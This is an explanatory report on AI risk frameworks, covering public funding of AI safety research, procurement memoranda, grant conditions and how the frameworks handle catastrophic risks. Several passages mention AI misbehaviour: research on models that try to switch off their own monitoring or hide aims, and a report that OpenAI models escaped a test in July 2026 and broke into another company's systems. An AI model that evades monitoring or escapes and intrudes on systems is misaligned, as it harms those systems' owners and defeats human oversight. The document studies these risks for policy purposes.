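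Standards bodies sometimes make stronger claims. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from Estonia's standards body EVS, cites preliminary Canadian research in which a 1 percent increase in certificates was associated with 0.14 percent lower emissions per unit of GDP. This correlation can't show that the certificates reduced emissions, because countries with many certificates may also have stricter laws or cleaner industries.

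### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, is the framework most similar to the NIST AI RMF. It is also free and organised by functions. Private companies can generally choose whether to use it, but federal agencies have had to use it since 2017.

The common claim that half of American organisations use the Cybersecurity Framework is based on a forecast. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent used it in 2015 and predicted that 50 percent would by 2020. Another common figure, 70 percent, comes from a 2016 survey and refers to organisations that regarded the framework as best practice, which doesn't show how many used it.

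The government struggled to measure adoption. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. These figures also don't measure whether adopters suffer fewer break-ins.

### What is known about AI standards

No reliable figure exists for how many organisations use the NIST AI RMF. Nobody keeps a register of users, and a company that applied only a small part of the framework could honestly say in a survey that it uses it. A survey percentage is of little use unless its publisher explains who answered, when, and what counted as adoption.

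ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to track because certifiers issue certificates. Amazon's cloud business obtained one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. But each company chooses which activities its certificate covers, so even a complete count of certificates wouldn't show how many AI systems the standard covers. Early holders also include large companies with big compliance departments, which makes a simple comparison between holders and other organisations especially misleading.

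No published study links adoption of either text to fewer incidents or less harm. Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence that they had taken the steps promised in their White House commitments, such as red-teaming, but did not measure whether those steps prevented incidents or harm.

Missing data is a large part of why it is hard to tell whether voluntary AI standards change what organisations do. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI has no equivalent reporting requirement. The new state laws require incident reports only from frontier developers, so they would not require a hospital to report that its sepsis alert had missed patients.

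Reported incidents can also rise when an organisation improves. A hospital that tests its sepsis alert separately for each ethnic group may find failures that a less careful hospital misses. If researchers only counted reports, the careful hospital would look more dangerous.

A randomised trial could avoid most of these problems. For example, a group of 40 hospitals could introduce ISO/IEC 42001 at 20 of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Independent doctors would then review the same number of patient records at every hospital and count the sepsis cases that the AI missed. Because the early hospitals were chosen at random, neither careful management nor a general improvement in AI could easily explain a large difference between the two groups.

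## How can the frameworks guide which AI research governments fund?

AI risk frameworks can help governments find research questions that need public money, but they are too general for choosing between competing proposals. So far, the main public programmes rarely use them even to find questions, and rely on scientific merit, national priorities or their own research agendas.

### What the OECD and UNESCO recommend

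The first of the OECD's five recommendations to governments is to consider long-term public investment in research on "challenging technical issues" and on AI's social, legal and ethical implications. This covers an engineer's work on detecting made-up chatbot answers, as well as a lawyer's work on who should pay for the damage those answers cause.

Governments should also consider funding open-source tools and open datasets that are representative and respect privacy. For example, a ministry could pay for a public collection of skin photographs covering all skin tones, taken with patients' consent. A small company could then test its mole detector on dark skin without finding patients itself.

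UNESCO's Recommendation asks member states to support AI research, especially on ethics, by funding it or giving others incentives to do so. It also asks them to train AI researchers in research ethics, bring in disciplines outside science and engineering, and encourage companies to share data with scientists, particularly in poorer countries.

Neither organisation names an amount or a share of the budget, so a government that spent 99 percent of its AI research money on faster chips and 1 percent on ethics could claim to have followed both texts.

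### From a missing measurement to a research project

The NIST AI RMF is more useful for this purpose because it lists particular measurements for organisations to make. If nobody can yet make one of them reliably, a funder has found a gap and has to check why it exists. If organisations lack staff or money, they need training or subsidies, but if no good method exists, research is needed.

The hospital with the sepsis alert had a problem of the second kind, because early treatment could make correct alerts look false. More staff training wouldn't solve this. A government could pay statisticians to compare ways of estimating the model's accuracy under these conditions, then publish the best method for every hospital to use.

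Such gaps are common. NIST lists measurement first among the challenges of managing AI risk. In its Playbook, NIST explains that AI fails in new ways, depends heavily on its training data and can behave differently depending on who operates it and where. When NIST outlined a proposed standard for testing AI, it did not expect to recommend specific methods, because they were changing too quickly.

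Some of the missing methods are basic. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the American privacy group EPIC, collects the actions that NIST suggests for its Measure function. One is to check that a proxy, a stand-in for something hard to measure, reflects what it is supposed to. For instance, a developer might use a quiz score as a proxy for a model's honesty, but a model that answers the quiz correctly can still mislead people.

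Two lists can help a funder find more gaps. The first is the Roadmap that accompanies NIST's framework. It lists ten priorities for further work. Six are research questions: how to test AI systems, how to handle conflicts between characteristics such as privacy and accuracy, whether the framework works, how people and AI should work together, how to explain a system's output, and how to set a reasonable risk tolerance. The other four are mostly practical tasks, such as writing tutorials and case studies.

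The second list, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public database *AI Risk Mitigations*, is much longer. Researchers screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. They ended up with 47 frameworks, including NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU's code of practice, from which they extracted 2,206 mitigations, or measures for reducing a risk. The database covers proposed measures, not which ones organisations use or how well they work.

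The table names four gaps, each with an invented project that could help to fill it.

| Gap | Source | Possible project |
|---|---|---|
| Do test results predict how a system performs in real use? | NIST's Roadmap and Playbook | Test 20 systems in a laboratory, then follow them for a year in clinics and benefit offices |
| When do people notice an AI system's mistakes? | NIST's Roadmap | Plant known errors in AI advice and count how many trained caseworkers catch |
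| How should an organisation set its risk tolerance? | NIST's Roadmap | Compare the limits that managers, outside experts and affected people choose for the same system |
| Which mitigations reduce harm? | NIST's Roadmap and the MIT database | Introduce one mitigation at randomly chosen organisations and compare their failures with those elsewhere |

Research can only partly fill the third gap. A study could find that patients would tolerate fewer missed cases than managers would, but someone still has to decide whose view should count.

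The MIT database also has limits as a guide to priorities. A mitigation that appears in 30 frameworks may just be easy to think of, and one that appears once may be a bad idea rather than a neglected one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests applying its categories to funding proposals as well. This would help a government see, for example, that it had funded forty projects on bias and none on human oversight.

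### What governments fund now

| Programme | Budget | How it chooses projects | Role of a risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the first round | Projects must address one of two questions about dangerous AI behaviour | None in defining the two questions |
| US federal AI research | $2.8 billion requested for 2026 | Each agency sets its own criteria | The 2023 national plan drew on the NIST AI RMF |
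| Horizon Europe | Over €3 billion a year planned for AI | Excellence, impact and quality of implementation | Ethics reviewers use EU guidelines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | C$27 million over five years | Expert review | No framework decides eligibility |

#### United Kingdom

The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The institute and its partners have awarded between £50,000 and £1 million each to more than 60 projects, according to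 the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try. A project on detecting when a model tries to switch off its own monitoring would address the first. The institute refers applicants to research agendas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research for further ideas.

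These questions are much narrower than the OECD's text, so reviewers can tell fairly easily whether a proposal fits. But the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. One large round is not long-term investment in the OECD's sense, since a doctoral student needs three or four years of support.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems. Applicants must show that the work would not happen without the grant.

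#### United States

The United States offers the clearest link between a risk framework and a research plan. Its 2023 National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan included a strategy for measuring and evaluating AI, and listed the NIST AI RMF among the texts that should inform that strategy. In April 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on rewriting the plan for the next three to five years (NITRD, 2025, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the new version to prioritise AI interpretability (understanding how a model produces its output), control and robustness, according to AIP, an American physics organisation. In August 2026 the office was still due to produce an AI plan (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*), and no replacement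 for the 2023 version seems to have appeared since.

The administration requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) imply about $4.2 billion for the year before, so the request would have cut funding by a third. But Congress decides the final amounts. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, by more than half. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, only 3 percent less than in 2025.

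The White House has proposed a similar cut for 2027. The NSF would spend $655 million on AI but could fund only 7 percent of competitive proposals in all fields, down from 18 percent, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, including $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), which tests advanced models. Government testing would therefore expand, while university researchers who might invent better tests would find it much harder to get grants.

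NSF also announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The institutes' subjects include mental health, new materials, drug development and human-AI collaboration. NSF linked this money to the AI Action Plan rather than a risk framework. An earlier institute, on trustworthy AI in law and society, had a closer connection to the risk frameworks because NIST helped fund it.

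These sums are small compared with what the government is spending to apply AI to science. By July 2026, agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is more than a hundred times the size of the Alignment Project, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Genesis Mission also pays for expensive scientific infrastructure. Kovac (2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) reports that federal research funding overall is set to fall in 2027.

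#### European Union and Canada

In October 2025 the European Commission announced that it aimed to double annual spending on AI under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to over €3 billion. The Commission publishes topics in advance, and outside experts score each proposal for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. Ethics reviewers then check the proposals that are likely to be funded, using the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Because this check comes after the scoring, the guidelines affect how researchers work more than what they study.

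Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also helps fund the Alignment Project, manages C$27 million of this for outside research. Its first grants included ten one-year projects of about C$100,000 each. These are much smaller than the Alignment Project's largest grants, but they suit a researcher who wants to test an idea before applying for more money.

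### How much public AI research money goes to safety?

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for government spending on AI safety research. The American budget tables divide AI spending by agency and field but have no line for safety. The National Science and Technology Council groups research on interpretability and control with defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, under the security and resilience of AI systems, and gives no separate amount for any of the three.

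As a rough comparison, NIST accounted for about $54 million of the 2026 request, or 1.9 percent. This figure includes some NIST work that has little to do with safety and omits safety research at other agencies, so safety's true share could be higher or lower. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Publication counts don't measure spending, but given the two figures, the best available guess for safety's share, narrowly defined, is a low single-digit percentage. Bengio and colleagues asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

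The share of AI research funding that goes to safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. Suppose a country spends $100 million on AI research, including $2 million on alignment, $5 million on protecting models from attack and $13 million on fairness and privacy. Its safety share is 2 percent if only alignment counts, 7 percent if security counts too, and 20 percent if fairness and privacy also count. A minister could accurately quote the last figure and a critic the first. If the government sorted its grants by NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, readers could work out the share using their own definition.

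### Should public money go where private incentives are weak?

The usual economic case for public research fits most of the gaps in NIST's Roadmap. Suppose a better way of testing sepsis alerts would cost £2 million to develop and save each of 50 hospitals £100,000. Together the hospitals would save £5 million, but no single hospital would pay to develop the method. A company that developed it would also struggle to recover its costs if competitors could copy it.

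The American government accepts the principle. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, guidance for the 2028 budget, Kratsios and Vought (2026) tell federal agencies to prioritise AI work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own". Their advice concerns AI for scientific discovery, but it applies at least as well to testing methods.

One objection is that companies already pay for safety research. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. The UK government also argues that lack of trust is one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove it. If so, developers have a commercial reason to solve alignment themselves.

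Developers have much more reason to pay for research that makes their products more reliable than for research that might show those products to be unsafe or help outsiders check their claims. Public money is probably most valuable for the latter. A government that wants independent evidence about OpenAI's models should pay for it without OpenAI's help, even if OpenAI would have no say over individual grants.

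### Can a framework rank proposals?

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first aims to improve tests of sepsis alerts and has a 60 percent chance of preventing 50 deaths a year, so its expected benefit is 30 lives a year. The second aims to detect hidden aims in advanced models and has a 5 percent chance of success. If success lowered the yearly risk of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000, the expected benefit would be 5 lives a year. If it lowered the risk by one in 1,000, the expected benefit would be 50 lives a year.

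The ranking of the two projects therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Critics are right that a framework can't determine the ranking, because both projects fit the OECD's phrase "trustworthy AI" and the NIST AI RMF gives no formula for weighing a likely small harm against an unlikely enormous one.

The framework can still help governments choose which research to fund. If a funder collected organisations' Measure 1.1 records of unmeasured risks and found that 40 hospitals had recorded the same problem, it would have good evidence of demand for a solution. Expert reviewers could then compare the proposals.

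Funders shouldn't rely on this method alone, because frameworks lag behind the technology. NIST left speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile, so a research programme based only on that profile might have missed much of what the Alignment Project studies. The AI Security Institute avoids this problem by also accepting proposals that address its two questions in ways it hasn't listed.

### Can safety research make AI more powerful?

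In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI system by comparing examples of its behaviour. Safety was one of their main motives. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Tests can also speed up AI development, because developers try to score well on them. The National Science and Technology Council lists benchmarks "to spur AI development" among the things agencies are funding.

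Some researchers reply that companies would have found these techniques anyway, and that a model that follows instructions is safer as well as more useful. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the safety gain is larger than the added danger. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter test, under which safety research should improve safety without noticeably improving general capabilities. A method for spotting sabotage in AI-written code would probably pass, but a method for keeping an AI agent on task for a week might not, even if it was presented as alignment research.

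This test often gives the same answer as the argument about private incentives. Developers will usually pay for research that makes their models more capable, so a public funder can leave that work to them. Interpretability research is harder to classify, because a tool that shows why a model fails can also help engineers build a stronger one. A funder of such work could ask applicants who would use the results first, and prefer projects whose first users would be independent testers.

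## How can governments attach the frameworks to grants and purchases?

A government can make a voluntary framework legally binding by requiring it in research grants and AI purchase contracts. These conditions work best when they add the specific limits that the frameworks leave open. The United States has dropped the NIST AI RMF from its main memoranda on federal AI but kept many similar practices. Since December 2025, it has also tried to use funding conditions to discourage states from regulating AI.

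### From voluntary text to contractual duty

Suppose a ministry offers a company €1 million to develop an AI tutor that helps children learn to read. The ministry can attach a framework to the funding in six main ways, and it can combine them.

| Method | Example | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Every applicant submits a risk assessment based on the NIST AI RMF | The ministry rejects the application unread |
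| Scoring criterion | The plan for managing risk earns up to 15 of 100 points | The company loses points but can still win |
| Contract clause | The tutor marks at least 90 percent of answers correctly, for native speakers and for second-language learners | The company is in breach of contract |
| Milestone | The ministry pays €400,000 only after an independent test confirms those figures | The ministry keeps the €400,000 |
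| Audit right | The ministry can inspect test records and run its own tests | Refusing access is a breach |
| Recovery of funds | The company repays the grant if it hid a failed test | The ministry can sue for the money |

The ministry should name the framework's version and the subcategories the company must apply, set the figures the company must meet, and specify who will test them. A clause that reads only "the company shall follow the NIST AI RMF" would be nearly useless, because NIST lets users choose among the framework's 72 subcategories and a court would struggle to say which ones the company had to apply.

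When a risk plan is only a scoring criterion, a company can win even if its plan scores zero. A company that earns all 85 points available for everything else and none for its plan beats one that earns 70 and 14, by 85 points to 84. Requiring at least 8 points for the plan would exclude the first company.

Paying in instalments as a company meets milestones is usually more useful than trying to recover money later, because it is easier to withhold money than to get it back from a small company that has already spent it. But a ministry that withholds an instalment from a struggling company may end up with no tutor, so officials are often reluctant to enforce the conditions.

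### American rules for using and buying AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, issues memoranda that tell agencies how to use and buy AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes them as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into working procedures. The memoranda bind agencies directly and affect companies through their contracts with agencies.

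#### What happened to the NIST AI RMF

Two 2024 OMB memoranda referred agencies to the NIST AI RMF. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety and encouraged agencies to add others from the NIST AI RMF and from international standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. M-24-18, which covered AI purchasing, recommended the NIST AI RMF for more specific advice (reproduced in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, 2024). The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025.

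| Memorandum | Subject | Role of the NIST AI RMF | Strongest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (March 2024, replaced) | Using AI | Encouraged as a source of extra practices | Stop using AI that lacks the minimum practices |
| M-24-18 (September 2024, replaced) | Buying AI | Recommended for advice | Contracts must let agencies monitor the AI |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Using AI | None | Stop high-impact uses that lack the minimum practices |
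| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Buying AI | None | Contracts must let agencies test with data the vendor hasn't seen |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Buying large language models | None | Agencies can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach |

The 2024 memoranda never required agencies to use the framework, so removing the references to it had limited effect. A footnote in M-24-10 had also encouraged agencies to consider that memorandum's minimum practices when setting criteria for grants. M-25-21 has no such footnote, which removes an already weak link between risk management and federal grants.

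#### Using AI: M-25-21

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. Agencies must test the AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

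M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency bases decisions about benefits on it or uses it for translations that directly inform a decision. The memorandum would probably have covered the system that misread Marta's medical letters if the agency using it had been American, and she should then have been able to ask for a human review. But OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so she couldn't have sued the agency for ignoring it.

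M-25-21 also leaves agencies more discretion than M-24-10 did in 2024. M-24-10 barred agencies from using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to stop using AI if they can't properly reduce its risks, but they no longer have to weigh those risks against the benefits. Instead, an official must sign to accept the risks. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations, and small pilot programmes are exempt.

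#### Buying AI: M-25-22

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, passes these duties on to vendors. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. They must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly and ban vendors from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.

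When the agency runs its own evaluations, it must use data that closely resembles real cases. The vendor should not be able to see this data, so that it can't tune its model to the test. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one. These terms address the main weakness of the NIST AI RMF, because the buyer can put a numerical standard in the contract and check whether the system meets it.

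OMB's 2024 memorandum said that contracts must not prohibit agencies from disclosing their test results. Its replacement, M-25-22, protects only internal disclosure, so a vendor could negotiate a clause that keeps poor results from the public.

#### Language models: M-26-04

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) has the toughest enforcement but the vaguest standard. Language models that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report problems. Agencies can also ask for bias test results, or for details of any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

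In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to make these requirements "material to eligibility and payment". An agency can then terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The wording may also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss from a contractor that knowingly makes a materially false claim for payment. But M-26-04 sets no score a model must reach to count as neutral. A contract that applied the same penalties to a measurable requirement, such as a maximum error rate for each group of users, would be easier to enforce fairly.

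The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies are still putting it into practice. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Defense Department sent its buyers template wording that they can adapt to the risk of each purchase, for use in requests to vendors and in final contracts. AI-specific purchasing rules from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October. They include changes that industry groups requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

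### Horizon Europe's ethics review

The EU attaches conditions to research grants through the ethics review in Horizon Europe. Applicants fill in a self-assessment, which includes whether they will develop or use AI. Independent experts review the answers and examine the most serious cases in more depth. They can clear a project, clear it with conditions or refuse clearance.

Suppose a university wants to train a chatbot on recordings of therapy sessions. The experts might require it to appoint an independent ethics adviser and to report by month six on how the chatbot performs for different groups of patients. The Commission writes these requirements into the grant agreement as deliverables, alongside the scientific ones. If the university ignores them, the Commission can suspend payments, reduce or end the grant, and audit the project for two years after the final payment.

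The EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI are voluntary, but a requirement based on them binds a university once it signs the grant agreement. The experts who review a project can also fit the conditions to it, which a standard clause can't do. For example, a project that records therapy sessions needs very different precautions from one that sorts galaxy images. The main weakness is that the review begins with the applicant's own answers, and researchers may not mention a risk they don't recognise.

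### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales applies a similar idea to its own projects. Since March 2022, it has required its agencies to complete a risk assessment for projects that use AI. The current version, the AI Assessment Framework, covers community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Staff rate each risk and record how they will reduce it. For some answers, they must pause and get legal or other specialist advice.

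Projects that cost more than A$5 million, or that draw on the state's Digital Restart Fund, can also be reviewed by a committee of AI experts as a second check, mainly if significant risks remain. The committee gives advice, but the agency remains responsible for the decision.

A spending threshold is easy to apply and helps the committee concentrate on large projects, but cost is a poor measure of risk. A tool that ranks reports of child abuse and costs A$300,000 could do more harm than a system that schedules road repairs and costs A$20 million. New South Wales partly solves this by requiring the self-assessment whatever a project costs, although the cheaper tool may still get no outside review.

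### A funding condition against state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 uses public money to discourage state AI regulation. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state AI laws it considers "onerous", and directed it to make states with those laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the BEAD programme, a $42 billion federal broadband fund. This is the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. The order also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.

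The order presents state laws as a burden on business. It describes them as "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", as quoted in GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*.

#### Is it legal?

The order relies on the president's authority over federal agencies and on the Commerce Department's power to run the BEAD broadband grant program under a 2021 infrastructure law. It applies the broadband condition only as far as federal law allows, but does not define that limit.

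Congress can attach conditions to money for states within limits that the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear in advance and relate to the purpose of the funding. They must not require anything unconstitutional or coerce states. In 2012 the court ruled that it was coercive to threaten states with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money if they refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That money made up over a tenth of an average state's budget.

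The AI condition probably isn't coercive by that standard, since the leftover broadband money is much smaller. States have stronger arguments that they had no clear notice of the condition and that only Congress could add it, because the 2021 statute doesn't mention AI laws. The second argument succeeded in 2018, when a federal appeals court ruled against an earlier Trump order because Congress had not authorised the president to withhold grants from cities that limited their co-operation with immigration officers.

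States can also argue that AI rules, such as those on hiring, have little to do with laying cables. The order's rationale is that conflicting state laws could hold back AI applications that depend on fast networks. That link is weak, but courts have rarely struck down a condition for being unrelated to the grant's purpose.

#### Status in December 2026

GovWin expected states to challenge the order in court, but no court appears to have ruled on the broadband condition, and no state seems to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. One reason is that the government has been slow to release the money to anyone. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that in June the head of the responsible agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed funds.

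*Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in early September NTIA assigned some of the remaining BEAD funds to a new bidding round and left other uses for a later update. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money, and *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) covers the senators' complaints. The delay may put pressure on states, because a legislature considering an AI bill can't tell what the bill would cost. But states kept passing AI laws in 2026, so the pressure can't have been very strong.

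A dispute over broadband rules in California shows how such a condition can work. California had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD grant for building networks, but accepting it would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California took the money but said that it still wanted to enforce two sets of rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). One is net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and the other requires certain telephone companies to serve anyone in their area. NTIA did not change its position (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). These rules don't concern AI, but a state with an AI law could face the same choice.

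### Worked example: a €50 million fund

Suppose a government has €50 million for 80 AI projects and wants all of them to manage risk properly. The simplest rule would require the same outside review of each project, at €50,000 per review. These figures are invented.

| Size of grant | Cost of review | Share of grant |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | €50,000 | 25% |
| €1 million | €50,000 | 5% |
| €10 million | €50,000 | 0.5% |

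The review costs the same in each case because much of the work doesn't depend on the size of the grant. An auditor has to learn what the system does, read the documents and write a report, whether the project employs two people or sixty. The expense would make little difference to a large consortium, but a small team would lose a quarter of its grant, about the cost of a part-time researcher for a year, and might not apply.

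The government could instead set up three tiers:

| Tier | Grants | Requirements | Cost per project | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 of €200,000 | A two-page risk statement and a named contact | €2,000 (1%) | €120,000 |
| Medium | 18 of €1 million | An impact assessment, tests for each user group and one milestone | €20,000 (2%) | €360,000 |
| Full | 2 of €10 million | An outside audit, incident reports and a right for the funder to run its own tests | €200,000 (2%) | €400,000 |

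The single rule would cost €4 million, or 8 percent of the fund, and three-quarters of that would go to reviewing the smallest projects. The tiers would cost €880,000, or 1.8 percent, and would still cover a much more thorough check of the two largest projects.

These tiers still have the weakness of the New South Wales threshold, because they depend on the size of the grant. Three of the small projects might be developing models that design proteins, which someone could misuse to make a toxin. Those projects would need a serious outside review even though their grants are small. If a shortened audit costs €60,000, it would take 30 percent of each grant, so the fund should pay for these audits itself. That would cost €180,000, less than one small grant, and bring the total to about €1.05 million.

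Applicants would then have no financial reason to hide a risk. But the government would need someone to read 60 risk statements and spot the three dangerous projects, and a careless reader could miss them.

### The limits of funding conditions

#### Funders without expertise

Many public bodies can't judge the documents they ask for. The Federation of American Scientists found that adding layers of AI guidance to ordinary purchasing rules can confuse agencies and vendors, especially about when to assess risks during a purchase. A small town buying a chatbot has even more trouble, since it may have one purchasing officer and no engineer.

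Sharing tools and expertise helps governments attach the frameworks to purchases. M-25-22 ordered the creation of a shared collection of contract clauses and other tools, but only federal agencies can use it. Opening most of it to states and cities would cost little. A shared committee like the one in New South Wales could also examine the riskiest purchases for public bodies that can't afford their own experts.

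#### Box-ticking

Vendors can often meet a condition with what they already have. Under M-26-04, a general email inbox satisfies the requirement for user feedback, and most large developers already publish an acceptable use policy and a summary of each model. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism is partly about timing, because a long contract could go unchanged for years. Under the memorandum, agencies should update old contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend them.

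Agencies can also avoid a condition by deciding that it doesn't apply. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to screen job applicants. In August 2026 the federal personnel office nevertheless advised that AI which helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, even though the recruiter formally makes the decision. An agency should treat such a ranking as high-impact.

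#### Limits on conditions for private recipients

Constitutions also protect companies and charities that take public money. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what a group said outside the funded programme.

A contract that sets an error rate for an AI tutor is safe under this reasoning, because it concerns the product the government is buying. A condition that required a developer to make its public chatbot express, or avoid, certain political views would be much harder to defend. M-26-04 is mostly safe, since it covers the models that agencies buy. But developers often sell the government nearly the same model they sell to everyone else, so a condition on the government's version may also affect the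 public one.

#### Little leverage over frontier developers

Funding conditions have little influence on companies that don't need the money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded that the company allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, even though it stood to lose the contract. Its revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the full contract was worth less than 2 percent of annual sales.

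Besides ending the contract, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other contractors. A large buyer can therefore hurt a frontier developer if it is willing to do much more than end a contract. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions rather than stronger safeguards, and a safety condition would depend on the same officials wanting to enforce it.

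Public funders have much more influence over universities and small companies, which may depend on a single grant. A funder could require a university laboratory to have its model tested for dangerous biological abilities before releasing it, and the laboratory would probably comply. The same funder could do very little about a more capable model that a company trained entirely with private money.

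## Do the frameworks cover catastrophic and long-term risks?

Most of the main frameworks cover at least one severe risk from AI, but none sets a level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Researchers have tried to set such limits using methods from aviation and nuclear power. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had already published a safety framework.

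### Four severe risks

The table shows whether the frameworks cover four risks. A model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It could also help someone carry out a cyberattack on many hospitals or power stations at once. People could lose control of an AI system that acts against their wishes. And many AI products could together weaken institutions such as courts, elections and the press, even if no single product did much damage.

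| Framework | Biological or chemical weapons | Large cyberattack | Loss of control | Gradual harm to institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Only under its general rule on catastrophic risk | Only under the same rule | A way to switch off a misbehaving system | Lists harm to democratic participation |
| Generative AI Profile | Named | Named | Not named | Misleading content |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Not named | Not named | A general assessment of effects on societies |
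| OECD Recommendation | Not named | Security in general | People can override or retire a system | Misinformation and democratic values |
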